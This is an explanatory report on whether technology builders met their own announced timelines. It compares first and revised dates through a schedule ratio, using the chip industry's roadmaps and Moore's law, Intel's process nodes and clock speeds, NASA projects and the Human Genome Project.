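# Technologies whose builders met or beat their own announced timelines

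## What counts as a builder meeting its own timeline?

An announced timeline is a builder's public statement that a described result will exist by a given date. A builder is a person or organisation making the technology it gives a date for, such as a chipmaker naming the year of its next processor, a space agency naming a launch month, or an AI company saying when it will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Investors, governments and rival firms plan around these dates, but many of them also discount the dates heavily because builders have long had a reputation for promising results sooner than they deliver them.

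Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) makes a typical complaint about AI, that the industry has made steady strides but keeps promising vast breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". People answer such complaints by citing famous projects that finished early, such as the Human Genome Project, which was completed before its 2005 target date. Whether these projects refute the complaint depends on how strongly it is worded.

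One punctual project disproves the claim that projects are always late, but not the claim that they are usually late, for which the evidence is strong. Think Insights, a management website, credits Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and the writer Dan Gardner with a review of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, of which 91.5% ran over budget, behind schedule or both. Some of those may have only run over budget, so the share that ran late is at most 91.5%. If the figure is accurate, more than 1,300 projects met both budget and date. The next project would still probably overrun, however many of those successes a report listed.

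Projects can be late on average even when most finish on time, because a few very long delays can raise the average considerably. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this pattern in the costs of large space projects. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that most of the projects that had finished development since 2009 avoided significant cost overruns, while three of 53 accounted for almost half of the total overruns.

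A builder that met its timeline shows that this is possible, and perhaps under what conditions, but it cannot show how often builders do so, especially if someone chose the case because the builder was on time.

There are also good reasons to expect builders to announce dates that are too early. The planning fallacy, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) attributes it to people imagining the steps ahead instead of considering how long similar jobs took before. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so its experts will tend to predict human-level AI too early. Company heads also have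 a motive to give early dates because they need to raise money. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* accepts that these reasons for optimism apply to the leaders of AI companies, but still advises against ignoring those leaders because they see the next systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

### Four kinds of statement

Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Estimation*, cite the software writer Steve McConnell's distinction between estimates, targets and commitments. An estimate is a prediction of how long a project will take, a target is a statement of a desirable business objective, and a commitment is a promise to deliver. McConnell observes in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* (Microsoft Press) that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment, or a plan to meet a target they already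 have. Arguments about technology dates involve the same confusion. Builders give dates in commitments, roadmaps, forecasts and private remarks, and each needs its own standard.

A commitment has money behind it, and the builder faces some consequence for missing it. Each large NASA project, for example, has an "agency baseline commitment", and NASA must report to Congress if a major milestone looks likely to slip six months or more past the date in it. GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains that the project manager works to a tighter internal agreement that already includes spare time, and that headquarters may hold more. The IMAP space probe launched in September 2025, three months ahead of a committed date that NASA had deliberately padded. Such padding isn't dishonest, since a promise ought to include slack, but it makes an early finish less surprising.

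A roadmap is a published series of dated milestones for one technology. A builder can meet some milestones on time and others years late, and a new edition can quietly replace the old one. Scoring a roadmap therefore requires checking each milestone separately and keeping the early editions.

A forecast is a statement of when the speaker expects something to happen, without a commitment to deliver it, so a miss may not be a failure. In 2016 a survey asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked the dates by which they had given milestones even odds of being reached, and found six too early and six too late. That is about as good a result as even-odds forecasts can achieve, but it would be a poor record for a contractor's commitments.

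Private remarks are the loosest kind of prediction. They are made to a colleague or a brother, with no reputation at stake, and the public hears of them later, often because the outcome made them a good story. One example is Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* describes the mistake he made, which is setting a firm lower limit on how soon a poorly understood technology can arrive. Such remarks are evidence of what builders believed, but they are not announced timelines, so finishing sooner than one predicted does not count as beating a timeline.

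A commitment, unlike a forecast, can also cause the work to finish on time. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about two thirds of their projects later than they had expected, but nearly three quarters on the day of the deadline. A builder who meets a hard date may therefore have predicted well, or may have added staff, dropped features and worked weekends to meet it. Both count as meeting the timeline, but only good prediction is a reason to trust the same builder's forecast about something it cannot speed up.

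### Six questions for every case

To say that a builder met its timeline, one needs to know who announced it, when, in what words, what date it gave, who judged the outcome, and whether the builder met the original version or a later one.

NASA's Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental aircraft, is a convenient test case. At the review where it fixes a project's cost and schedule, NASA promised a first flight by January 2022. GAO, an outside auditor, judged the result. The aircraft flew in October 2025, 45 months after the original date and 12 months after the revised date of October 2024. NASA had approved the revised date in January 2024, two years after the original had passed. Had the aircraft flown in September 2024, NASA could have announced a flight ahead of schedule, even though it would have been 32 months late by the original date.

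It matters who judges whether a builder met its timeline, because there is usually more than one set of numbers to choose from. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that a project often has several cost estimates and several versions of the final cost, and that managers may give out whichever pair looks best. The same choice exists with dates.

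There is more disagreement about which version of the promise to score. The first-announced date is the one in the earliest public statement of a target. A revised date is a later date, or a later wording of the target, that replaces the first. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend using the budget at the time of the decision to build as their baseline. Two critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer the later budget at the signing of the contract. The later baseline yields smaller overruns, since estimates tend to improve as delivery approaches. Flyvbjerg's group concede that it is the right one for judging a contractor, but they want to know whether the people who approved the project had good information, and those people made their decision without the later figure.

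The same reasoning favours judging a builder by the first date it announced. An investor or a minister who acts on that announcement knows only the date it gives. Early dates rest on limited knowledge, and a builder that corrects a date as soon as it knows better is behaving well. For that reason, a report should give the revised date beside the first and note how early the correction came, but it should not drop the first date.

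American law on weapons costs shows how revising a baseline can keep an overrun from being counted. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to report large cost growth, called a breach, to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* recounts that the defence act for fiscal year 2006 required costs to be measured against each programme's original baseline as well, so that the Pentagon could not avoid a breach by setting a new one. The change left a loophole at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50% above their original estimates, but neither counted as a breach because the new rules also allowed the original estimate to be revised to the current one.

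An official "original" date may not be the first one announced. NASA sets its baselines only near the end of preliminary design, when the project team is supposed to have finished developing the technology. Any target year that officials mentioned in public before then was probably more optimistic.

### The schedule ratio

The schedule ratio is the time a builder took divided by the time it first said it would take, both measured from the first announcement. A ratio below 1 means the builder finished early, and a ratio above 1 means it finished late.

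Take an invented company that announces, in January 2010, a new battery by January 2014. In January 2013, three years in, it moves the date to January 2015, and in January 2015 it delivers. It promised four years and took five:

schedule ratio = 5 / 4 = 1.25

The company will still describe the battery as on time in its press release, which is true by the revised date. If it delivers two months sooner, in November 2014, it can say "ahead of schedule" even though the ratio is 58 months over 48, or about 1.21.

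Three public works that Buehler and colleagues describe allow the same sum, in whole calendar years:

| Project | Announced | First date | Finished | Years promised | Years taken | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian transcontinental railway | 1871 | 1881 | 1885 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Retractable roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium | 1969 | 1976 | 1989 | 7 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Sydney Opera House | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |

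The Sydney figure is kind to the builders, because what opened in 1973 was a scaled-down version of the original plan.

A ratio of actual to predicted time needs the delay beside it, because a six-month slip gives 1.5 on a one-year promise but 1.05 on a ten-year one. A date set when the work is nearly done should be easier to meet, but it can still be missed. Buehler's group asked 37 students, all close to finishing a thesis, when they would hand it in. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a ratio of 1.64, excluding four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Only 11 of the 37 met their own best estimate. Students who predicted a longer wait did take longer, however (the correlation was 0.77), so anyone who knew the usual slippage could have corrected for it. For the same reason, a builder's dates are more useful to an outsider if the builder is late by a steady factor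 than if it is late at random.

Unfinished projects have no ratio yet and are easy to mistake for punctual ones. In 2026, GAO compared 18 NASA projects in development with their original baselines, and twelve still had their original date. Those twelve included one that NASA had cancelled and three on which it had stopped or paused work. Four of the 18 had finished. IMAP was three months early, and the other three were between 34 and 45 months late.

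### Which milestone the date refers to

A milestone is a described result with a test that shows whether the builder has reached it. The choice of milestone can change the verdict more than any revision of dates. Suppose the battery company had promised only "a new battery" in four years. A cell works in the laboratory after four years, regulators approve a product after seven, and most new cars carry one after twelve. The ratio of actual to promised time is then 1.0, 1.75 or 3.0, depending on the milestone, and the company, its customers and its critics can each choose a different one without saying anything false.

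Real milestones can be almost as ambiguous. GAO's list of completed NASA projects gives the event that ended each project's development, usually a launch. It describes the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (2009) and the Glory satellite (2011) as "Launched but did not reach orbit". If launch is the milestone, the observatory met it in 2009, but scientists who wanted a working satellite had to wait for its successor, which launched in 2014. Other projects on the list ended development with a "first flight", an "initial capability" or "minimum success", all easier to reach than routine use.

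Builders may also predict the dates of later stages less accurately than those of earlier ones. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examined two large national surveys of technology experts, one German and one Austrian. The experts who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be optimistic, and those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the field and to their underestimating the problems of turning an idea into a working product and getting people to adopt it. On that evidence, a company's date for a laboratory demonstration deserves more trust than its date for widespread use. AGI is a harder case because it has no agreed test, so if a company announced it on the promised day, outsiders would have no settled way to check.

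## Did the chip industry keep to its published roadmaps?

Chipmaking is a good first case because the industry published dates for its own progress, and several editions of those forecasts survive. The first was a 1965 magazine forecast, which companies later turned into a shared roadmap. Some companies, notably Intel, also announced their own dates.

### Moore's forecast and its revision

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, most of them transistors, which act as tiny switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, so he was a builder in this report's sense. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components a chip should carry if each is to be as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more thinly, but a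 larger circuit is also more likely to contain a fault, which pushes the cost back up. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected that rate to last at least ten more years, which would give 65,000 components by 1975. (Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, and 64 × 1,024 is 65,536.)

Moore made this forecast by extending a line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He did check that the result was physically possible. At the component sizes of the day, 250,000 components would fit on a square inch, so 65,000 needed only a quarter of one. He thought the industry needed only engineering, not fundamental research, to get there.

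Moore's forecast of ten doublings in ten years came close, though he later said he was just trying to convey that the technology "had a future" (quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*). The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in that time. At that pace, the tenth would have come after about 11.1 years, a schedule ratio of 1.11. Because growth was exponential, even this short delay meant that chips had half the predicted number of components at the ten-year mark.

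In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. He based this on the causes of growth since 1959. Doubling every year for 16 years comes to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which left less of the surface idle. Moore saw no reason for the gains from larger chips and finer lines to slow down, but little idle surface was left, and he expected better design to add at most another factor of four.

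The revised rate lasted much longer than the first. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger calculates that the transistor count of Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the company's first processor. Larger chips accounted for part of this growth. Chip area grew 14% every two years, so transistor density, the number per unit area, rose by a factor of about 1.75 every two years.

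People now use "Moore's law" for both versions and for a third. The planners of the industry's 1994 roadmap took the law to mean a fourfold increase every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. Over a decade, doubling every year gives growth of about 1,000 times, every 18 months about 100 times, and every two years 32 times, so someone who wants to show that the law held can choose the rate that best fits the record. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that Moore's law is praised as a "stable ruler", given its actual record.

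### How the industry wrote its roadmaps

A process node is a named generation of chip manufacturing. In the early 1990s, the name was the size of a chip's smallest features, such as 250 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Each node shrinks lengths to about 0.7 times those of the previous node, so the same circuit fits into about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

No chipmaker can introduce a new generation of manufacturing technology, or node, alone. Chipmakers buy their materials, measuring tools and lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern onto the silicon) from other firms. Some of these products take many years to develop, and a supplier that finishes long before the others has a product that nobody can use yet. American chipmakers began to plan together in 1987 through SEMATECH, a research consortium.

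Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the process from inside SEMATECH. In 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government drew up a plan called MicroTech 2000, which aimed to put the industry about one generation ahead of forecasts by 2000. Companies generally thought this was possible but doubted it would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body whose technology committee Moore chaired, then sponsored a 15-year roadmap. In November 1992 about 200 people, divided into eleven working groups, met in Texas for three days. The groups had circulated drafts beforehand and used the meeting to check their plans against one another, since finer printing is of little use without wiring to match. For each generation they agreed on a feature size, a memory capacity, a chip size and a cost per square centimetre of silicon.

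The association repeated the exercise in 1994 with almost 300 people. Many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years, but the participants could not agree on how fast it would slow, so the organisers assumed it would not slow. The dates were therefore extrapolated from Moore's law, and the working groups added the inventions that would be needed to meet them.

Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the roadmap effort in the late 1990s, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* dates the first international edition to 1998. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) counts more than 800 contributors to the 2001 edition. Andrew Kahng, who chaired that edition's design group, describes the roadmap as a set of requirements for suppliers and lists "requirement" against "prediction" among its tensions. Engineers used the term "red brick" for a requirement that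 nobody yet knew how to meet. Such an entry is hardly a promise, and judging the roadmap as a set of promises holds it to a standard that its writers did not accept.

Nobody faced a penalty for missing the roadmap dates, but companies had a reason to beat them. Every competitor could read the same dates, so a chipmaker that only met them could expect no lead. In a talk published in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Bill Spencer of SEMATECH said he saw no obvious reason why the industry had moved from three-year to two-year generations, other than that a group of companies had discussed it and decided that it was possible and therefore desirable.

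### Roadmap dates and actual dates

The roadmap had a better test for whether a milestone had been met than most technology promises do. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, part of the international roadmap's 2000 update, dates a node to the year when a factory using production equipment first ships more than 10,000 chips a month, so a laboratory sample would not count. The committee also required a second company to start production within three months.

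The industry reached 350 nm on schedule, in 1995, and then pulled ahead. Semiconductor Digest dates the start of 250 nm production to 1997, a year early. JEITA, the Japanese electronics trade association, records in its version of the 1999 roadmap that companies shipped 180 nm products that year, although both the 1992 and the 1994 editions had listed 180 nm for 2001. The industry reached 130 nm in 2001, which Semiconductor Digest notes was a year ahead of the 1999 edition. The gap is wider against the first edition to list each node:

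| Node | First listed in | Date listed | Date reached | Years promised | Years taken | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1992 | 1995 | 1995 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 250 nm | 1992 | 1998 | 1997 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 180 nm | 1992 | 2001 | 1999 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 130 nm | 1994 | 2004 | 2001 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |

(The 1992 edition had 120 nm for 2004, which the 1994 edition relaxed to 130 nm.)

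These ratios are impressive, particularly for dates up to ten years ahead. They also show that the planners misjudged the pace and were slow to correct their error. The 1994 edition gave 2004 as the date for 130 nm. That moved to 2003 in the 1997 edition, 2002 in the 1999 edition and 2001 in the 2000 update. By 1998 the committees had noticed that generations were coming faster, perhaps every two years, but in 1999 they still assumed a three-year wait for the next one. Kahng's 2002 slides again forecast that memory chips would return to a three-year cycle, then add "but….so we have said before".

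The result here also depends on the choice of first announced date. The MicroTech 2000 plan of 1991 called for 250 nm in 1996 and 180 nm in 1998. The industry reached both a year late, taking 1.2 and 1.14 times as long as planned. The 1992 roadmap is the fairer baseline, because MicroTech 2000 was deliberately more ambitious than forecasts at the time and the companies never adopted it as their schedule. But they published their slower dates a year after MicroTech 2000 had laid out faster ones, so the 1992 roadmap seems to have contained slack, as NASA's committed date for the IMAP probe did.

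Finer lines arrived ahead of schedule, but some other roadmap entries did not. The 1994 edition listed one-gigabit memory chips for 2001, together with the 180 nm node. The node arrived in 1999, but the 2000 update put volume production of one-gigabit chips in 2003. The comparison is rough because the 1994 date is for first shipment rather than volume production. Still, the industry was much less ahead of schedule on memory capacity than on line widths.

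The planners were also wrong about some of the methods. At the 1987–88 workshops they listed X-rays as an option for printing 350 nm features, and in 1994 they still expected the industry to move away from light-based printing eventually, though they had no preferred replacement. In Kahng's overview of the 2001 edition, light-based printing lasts until the 65 nm node. Spencer explained in his talk that engineers had found ways to print finer lines with the same wavelength of light, which people had thought impossible. The industry could therefore meet a date without knowing beforehand which method it would use, as long as it had several available.

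An industry also has an advantage over a single company, because a roadmap date counts as met once two companies make it. If five chipmakers each have an independent 50% chance of making a date, at least two will make it 81% of the time. The real advantage is smaller, because chipmakers share suppliers and one late machine can delay them all. Still, the roadmap's record is not a good reason to expect the same punctuality from a single company.

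### Clock speeds

Intel's early forecasts for clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, were much too low. Gelsinger recalls that in 1989 the company predicted a processor for the year 2000 running at over 0.25 gigahertz (GHz, or billion steps per second). By August 2001 Intel was selling one at 2 GHz.

Intel's next forecasts were too high. In February 2001 Gelsinger predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. That August, another Intel executive expected the design of the Pentium 4, Intel's main desktop chip, to reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). In October 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 planned for 2005. Singer (2004), in *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, reported that the company's fastest chips ran at 3.4 GHz and that it would concentrate on chips with two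 processor cores instead.

The 2001 roadmap made the same mistake in a milder form:

| Year | Clock speed in the 2001 roadmap | Intel desktop processor on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2 GHz |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.4 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | about 3 GHz |

The roadmap gave a clock speed of 28.8 GHz for 2016. Intel sold chips with more than a billion transistors by 2010, as Gelsinger had forecast, but his forecast for clock speed was too high by a factor of roughly seven to ten.

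The reason was heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In ideal scaling, each new node multiplies C and V by 0.7 and f by 1.4, and puts twice as many transistors in the same area. The heat per unit area then hardly changes:

2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.96

Kahng's slides show that designers were doing something else. They doubled the clock speed at each node and cut the voltage only to 0.85 of its previous value:

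2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 2.0

The heat per unit area doubled with every generation, not counting the heat from current leaking through idle transistors. Speed was also running into a second limit. About half of the improvement had come from faster transistors and the rest from doing less work in each step. The work in a step can be cut only so far before the step does nothing useful.

Intel's engineers knew that power consumption was an obstacle to faster chips, but they underestimated how soon it would stop them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* recalls that Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, presented a chart of rising power density in 1999. Gelsinger warned in his paper that the trend led to "prohibitively large" power consumption and recommended putting several processors on one chip, which Intel later did. He still forecast clock speeds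 of 20 to 30 GHz. Kahng's group had more or less accepted the limits by 2001 and lengthened its forecast doubling time for clock speed to about three years, but even that was far too fast.

Of all these figures, only the 4 GHz chip was a product with a date. Intel cancelled it, so it has no schedule ratio.

### What a node's name measures

A company can meet a date for "the 130 nm node" only if people agree on what the term means. By 2001 it referred to half the distance from one line to the next in a memory chip. In a processor the same measurement was 150 nm, while the gate, the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off, was 65 nm long. Two years earlier, as Semiconductor Digest noted, the roadmap committee had redefined the node by shortening its processor gates from 100 nm to 85 nm. The committee also renamed later nodes, changing 100 nm to 90 nm and 70 nm to 65 nm, so that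 the sequence more closely followed the rule that each node is 0.7 times the size of the one before.

Today's process names don't describe any physical size. Intel's current process is called 18A, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. Read literally, that is 1.8 nm, or about seven silicon atoms in a row, and no transistor on the chip is that small. The number only indicates that 18A comes after the processes with higher numbers. Since each company now decides what to call a new node, outsiders who want to check whether a company met its date need other evidence, such as how many chips it ships, how many of them work and who buys them.

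### Intel's own dates

Intel's 10 nm process was several years late. In 2021, under its new chief executive, Gelsinger, the company promised to catch up by completing "five nodes in four years", which meant finishing the last one, 18A, by 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, Intel began volume production of processor parts on 18A in the second half of 2025. Counted in whole years, the last node took the four years Intel had promised, a schedule ratio of 1.0. This ratio doesn't show whether Intel completed all five nodes, and the company could have saved time by skipping an earlier one.

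Reaching volume production was also easier than making the process work well. Lip-Bu Tan, who succeeded Gelsinger, said in November 2026 that 18A's yield, the share of chips that work, had been "horrible" when he took over in March 2025 and had since reached 70%. He did not say how Intel measures yield. Tom's Hardware considers 70% roughly normal for a new process at this stage.

Outside customers have taken longer still, and Intel most needs to win them over because it wants to compete with the Taiwanese firm TSMC in making chips for other companies. Tan announced the first external 18A customer at the same conference. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that he did not name the customer or the size of the deal, and that the order is for a refined version, 18A-P, which entered early low-volume production only in June 2026. It is also unclear in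 what sense this customer is the first, since Microsoft committed in 2024 to using 18A. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Intel (2026) reported $6.7 billion of revenue for its manufacturing arm, but subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company total. Most of the arm's work was evidently still for Intel. An outside chip designer who had planned around the 2021 promise would probably have waited longer than Intel's own processor teams did.

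The next date on Intel's roadmap is 2028, when it expects to begin high-volume production of 14A (Shilov 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*). The company's finance chief has said that defects are falling faster than expected and that Intel has not seen such performance since its 22 nm process (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*). This is encouraging, but it comes from a company looking for customers, and the record of 18A suggests treating 2028 as the date for Intel's own production only.

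### Did the targets cause the progress?

When a newsletter of the engineering society IEEE reprinted Moore's 1965 article in 2006, the abstract called his law "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The argument is that chips improved on schedule because everyone involved expected them to. A maker of lithography machines will spend heavily on a new model if it expects chipmakers to need one in three years, and chipmakers will build factories for the machine if they expect it to be ready. Each expectation is reasonable only because the other side shares it, and a published date helps them all plan for the same schedule. Kahng made the stronger claim that the industry could not progress without such coordination.

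The timing gives the argument some support. By Spencer's account, generations had lasted three years since the 1960s, and they shortened to two soon after the first roadmap appeared. But the industry also had more money by then. Spencer noted that sales roughly tripled between 1992 and 1995, while memory makers earned large profits. Semiconductor Digest credits the two-year pace partly to a relatively easy lithography transition. The roadmap, the profits and the easier lithography all came within a few years of one another, so the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

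Two facts count against the strong claim that the target alone caused the progress. Chips had been improving at a steady rate for about three decades before anyone wrote a roadmap. The same companies, planning with the same tables, also missed their clock speed targets by a wide margin. Coordination could get the necessary tools built at the right time, but it could not remove the heat that faster clocks produced. The weaker claim that a shared target speeds up progress that is physically possible and that someone will pay for fits the evidence better.

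Keeping to the target has become more expensive. Moore thought in 1965 that engineering effort alone would be enough. By 2001 a factory cost well over $2 billion, and Kahng gave a second definition of a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that sustaining Moore's law took a growing number of researchers over the decades. This growing effort does not appear in a chart of transistor counts, where the line stays straight. Anyone who extends that line to predict when a future chip will arrive also assumes that companies will keep increasing their spending.

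## Why did the Human Genome Project finish before its 2005 date?

The Human Genome Project set out to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy (DOE) led it, and research centres in five other countries took part. Its timeline was much closer to a commitment than the chip roadmaps, which listed targets for many competing companies, because the project had one main result, one end date and public money.

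### The promise and the result

NIH and DOE presented their plan to members of the congressional appropriations committees in mid-February 1990, according to Human Genome News' *Five-Year Plan Goes to Capitol Hill* (1990). The published plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), estimated that the work would need about $200 million a year for approximately 15 years. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a press release from NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, says Congress was told at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. The release, dated 14 April 2003, declared the project complete at a cost of $2.7 billion.

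From February 1990 to the end of 2005 is about 190 months, and the project took 158:

schedule ratio = 158 / 190 ≈ 0.83

Some of this lead depends on when the count starts. Congress first gave NIH and DOE money for the project in fiscal year 1988, and the agencies budgeted about $162 million over three years that they described as a time for getting organised. They started counting the 15 years only in October 1990, when they put the plan into effect, although a National Research Council committee had already recommended a 15-year project in 1988. If the 15 years are counted from the first funding in October 1987, the sequence was due in October 2002 and arrived six months late, a ratio of about 1.04. That is a harsh reading, since the early planners expected the work to take "at least" 15 years.

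The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the $3 billion covered only the two American agencies, NIH and DOE. Lambright (2002), in *Managing “Big Science”*, adds several hundred million dollars from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and money from other governments. The sequence may well have cost as much as the original estimate. In 1990, the agencies had asked Congress not to reduce funding in response to foreign contributions, because the extra money would shorten the work.

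### A date set before the method existed

Nobody in 1990 could have sequenced the human genome, that is, read its three billion bases in order, at the price the agencies quoted. Sequencing cost $2 to $5 per base, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the project's entire budget. One person with one of the best machines could sequence about 2,000 bases a day, and at that rate the genome would take some 4,100 years. The longest published genome was a virus's, with 170,000 bases.

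The agencies therefore put off most of the sequencing. They planned to spend the first five years making maps, which show where landmarks lie along each chromosome, and looking for cheaper sequencing methods. They would not sequence even one whole human chromosome until the price fell below 50 cents a base. At 50 cents, the full sequence would cost $1.5 billion, half the budget. They wrote that it was "by no means certain" that improving the existing machines would lower the price enough.

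The managers revised the plan in 1993, two years before it was due to run out. Francis Collins, who had just taken over NIH's part of the project, and David Galas, who had run DOE's, reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the project was on or ahead of schedule, particularly in mapping. They were less confident about sequencing. They expected to reach a cost of 50 cents a base, but not to sequence fast enough to cover the genome, and they estimated that meeting the 2005 date would take an immediate $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The whole project received $171 million in 1993, against a projected need of $219 million, and DOE puts the 1994 total at about $170 million. Lambright writes that Collins himself saw the project as falling behind.

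In 1998, the project's managers moved its finish date forward from 2005. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) set out a plan to complete the sequence by the end of 2003, with a "working draft" of at least 90% of the genome in 2001. By September 1998, eight of the project's 15 years had passed, and public databases held 180 million bases of human sequence, about 6% of the total. At that average rate, the project would have taken more than a century. But the managers had some reason for confidence, because the 1993 plan had called for 80 million bases from all organisms by 1998, and the databases held 291 million.

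The project's leaders moved the draft's deadline forward again five months later. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed finishing the draft by the spring of 2000. The centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, and the new date required them to raise their output about tenfold within months. Attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. President Clinton announced the draft on 26 June 2000, just after spring ended but 18 months before the date set in 1998.

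### Which goals moved

DOE publishes an official list of goals and completion dates, DOE's *Research Goals*, which first appeared in the journal *Science* in 2003. Setting it beside the 1990 plan shows how the targets changed:

| Area | Goal in the 1990 plan | Goal in the official list | Result in the official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | Markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart by 1995 | The same, with no deadline | 1 centimorgan apart, September 1994 |
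| Physical map | A marker about every 100,000 bases by 1995 | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers, October 1998 |
| Cost of sequencing | 50 cents a base within five years | Under 25 cents | Under 9 cents, November 2002 |
| Human sequence | The complete sequence of human DNA | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% of that part, April 2003 |
| Human variation | None | 100,000 mapped differences between people | 3.7 million, February 2003 |
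| Training | 600 trainees a year by the fifth year | Not listed | Not listed |

(A centimorgan measures how often two markers get separated in inheritance, and corresponds very roughly to a million bases.)

The genetic map came a year early and in finer detail than the plan required. The physical map came three years after its original deadline. The managers moved that deadline from 1995 to 1998 but kept the goal the same, since one marker every 100,000 bases comes to 30,000 markers. The official list leaves out original deadlines, so it does not show the delay. The map had 52,000 markers in October 1998 and may have passed 30,000 some time earlier.

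Collins and Galas dropped the training goal in 1993 because universities did not have the capacity to train so many people across several disciplines. Other goals were so loose that the project could hardly miss them. For identifying genes, the official list gives the goal only as "full-length human cDNAs", which are laboratory-made DNA copies of the messenger RNA from genes, with no number specified. In 1990, NIH and DOE named the mouse as one of five kinds of organism whose genomes they would help to map and sequence, but it is missing from that goal in the official list, and in 2003 NHGRI counted a draft of its genome as a "bonus".

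The managers also raised several targets. They halved the price goal and then beat the new figure by a wide margin, and in 1998 they added human variation as a goal. They seem to have changed the goals more because of what they learned along the way than to make the project look good. The important exception is the human sequence itself, for which they lowered the goal from all of the DNA to 95% of part of it.

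### What made the work faster

The project finished early mainly because sequencing became cheaper. The standard method makes many copies of a stretch of DNA, each of which stops at a different base, and then uses an electric current to pull the copies through a gel. Short copies travel faster than long ones, so a machine can read the sequence by detecting the last base of each copy as it passes. Older machines used a flat slab of gel. New machines, which arrived in 1999, used thin tubes called capillaries that they could fill automatically, so they needed much less human labour.

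NIH and DOE had already listed capillaries in 1990 among several techniques to support in case improvements to existing machines did not lower the price enough. The others included mass spectrometry and new kinds of microscopy. Chipmakers had likewise kept several options for printing finer lines. In *The Human Genome Project* (2003), their own account of running it, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos admit that the capillary machines performed poorly for the first few months. They also credit robots, better enzymes and dyes, and software that tracked samples. By January 2000 the centres together were reading 1,000 bases a second, up from about 1,000 a day at the best-equipped laboratories in the mid-1980s.

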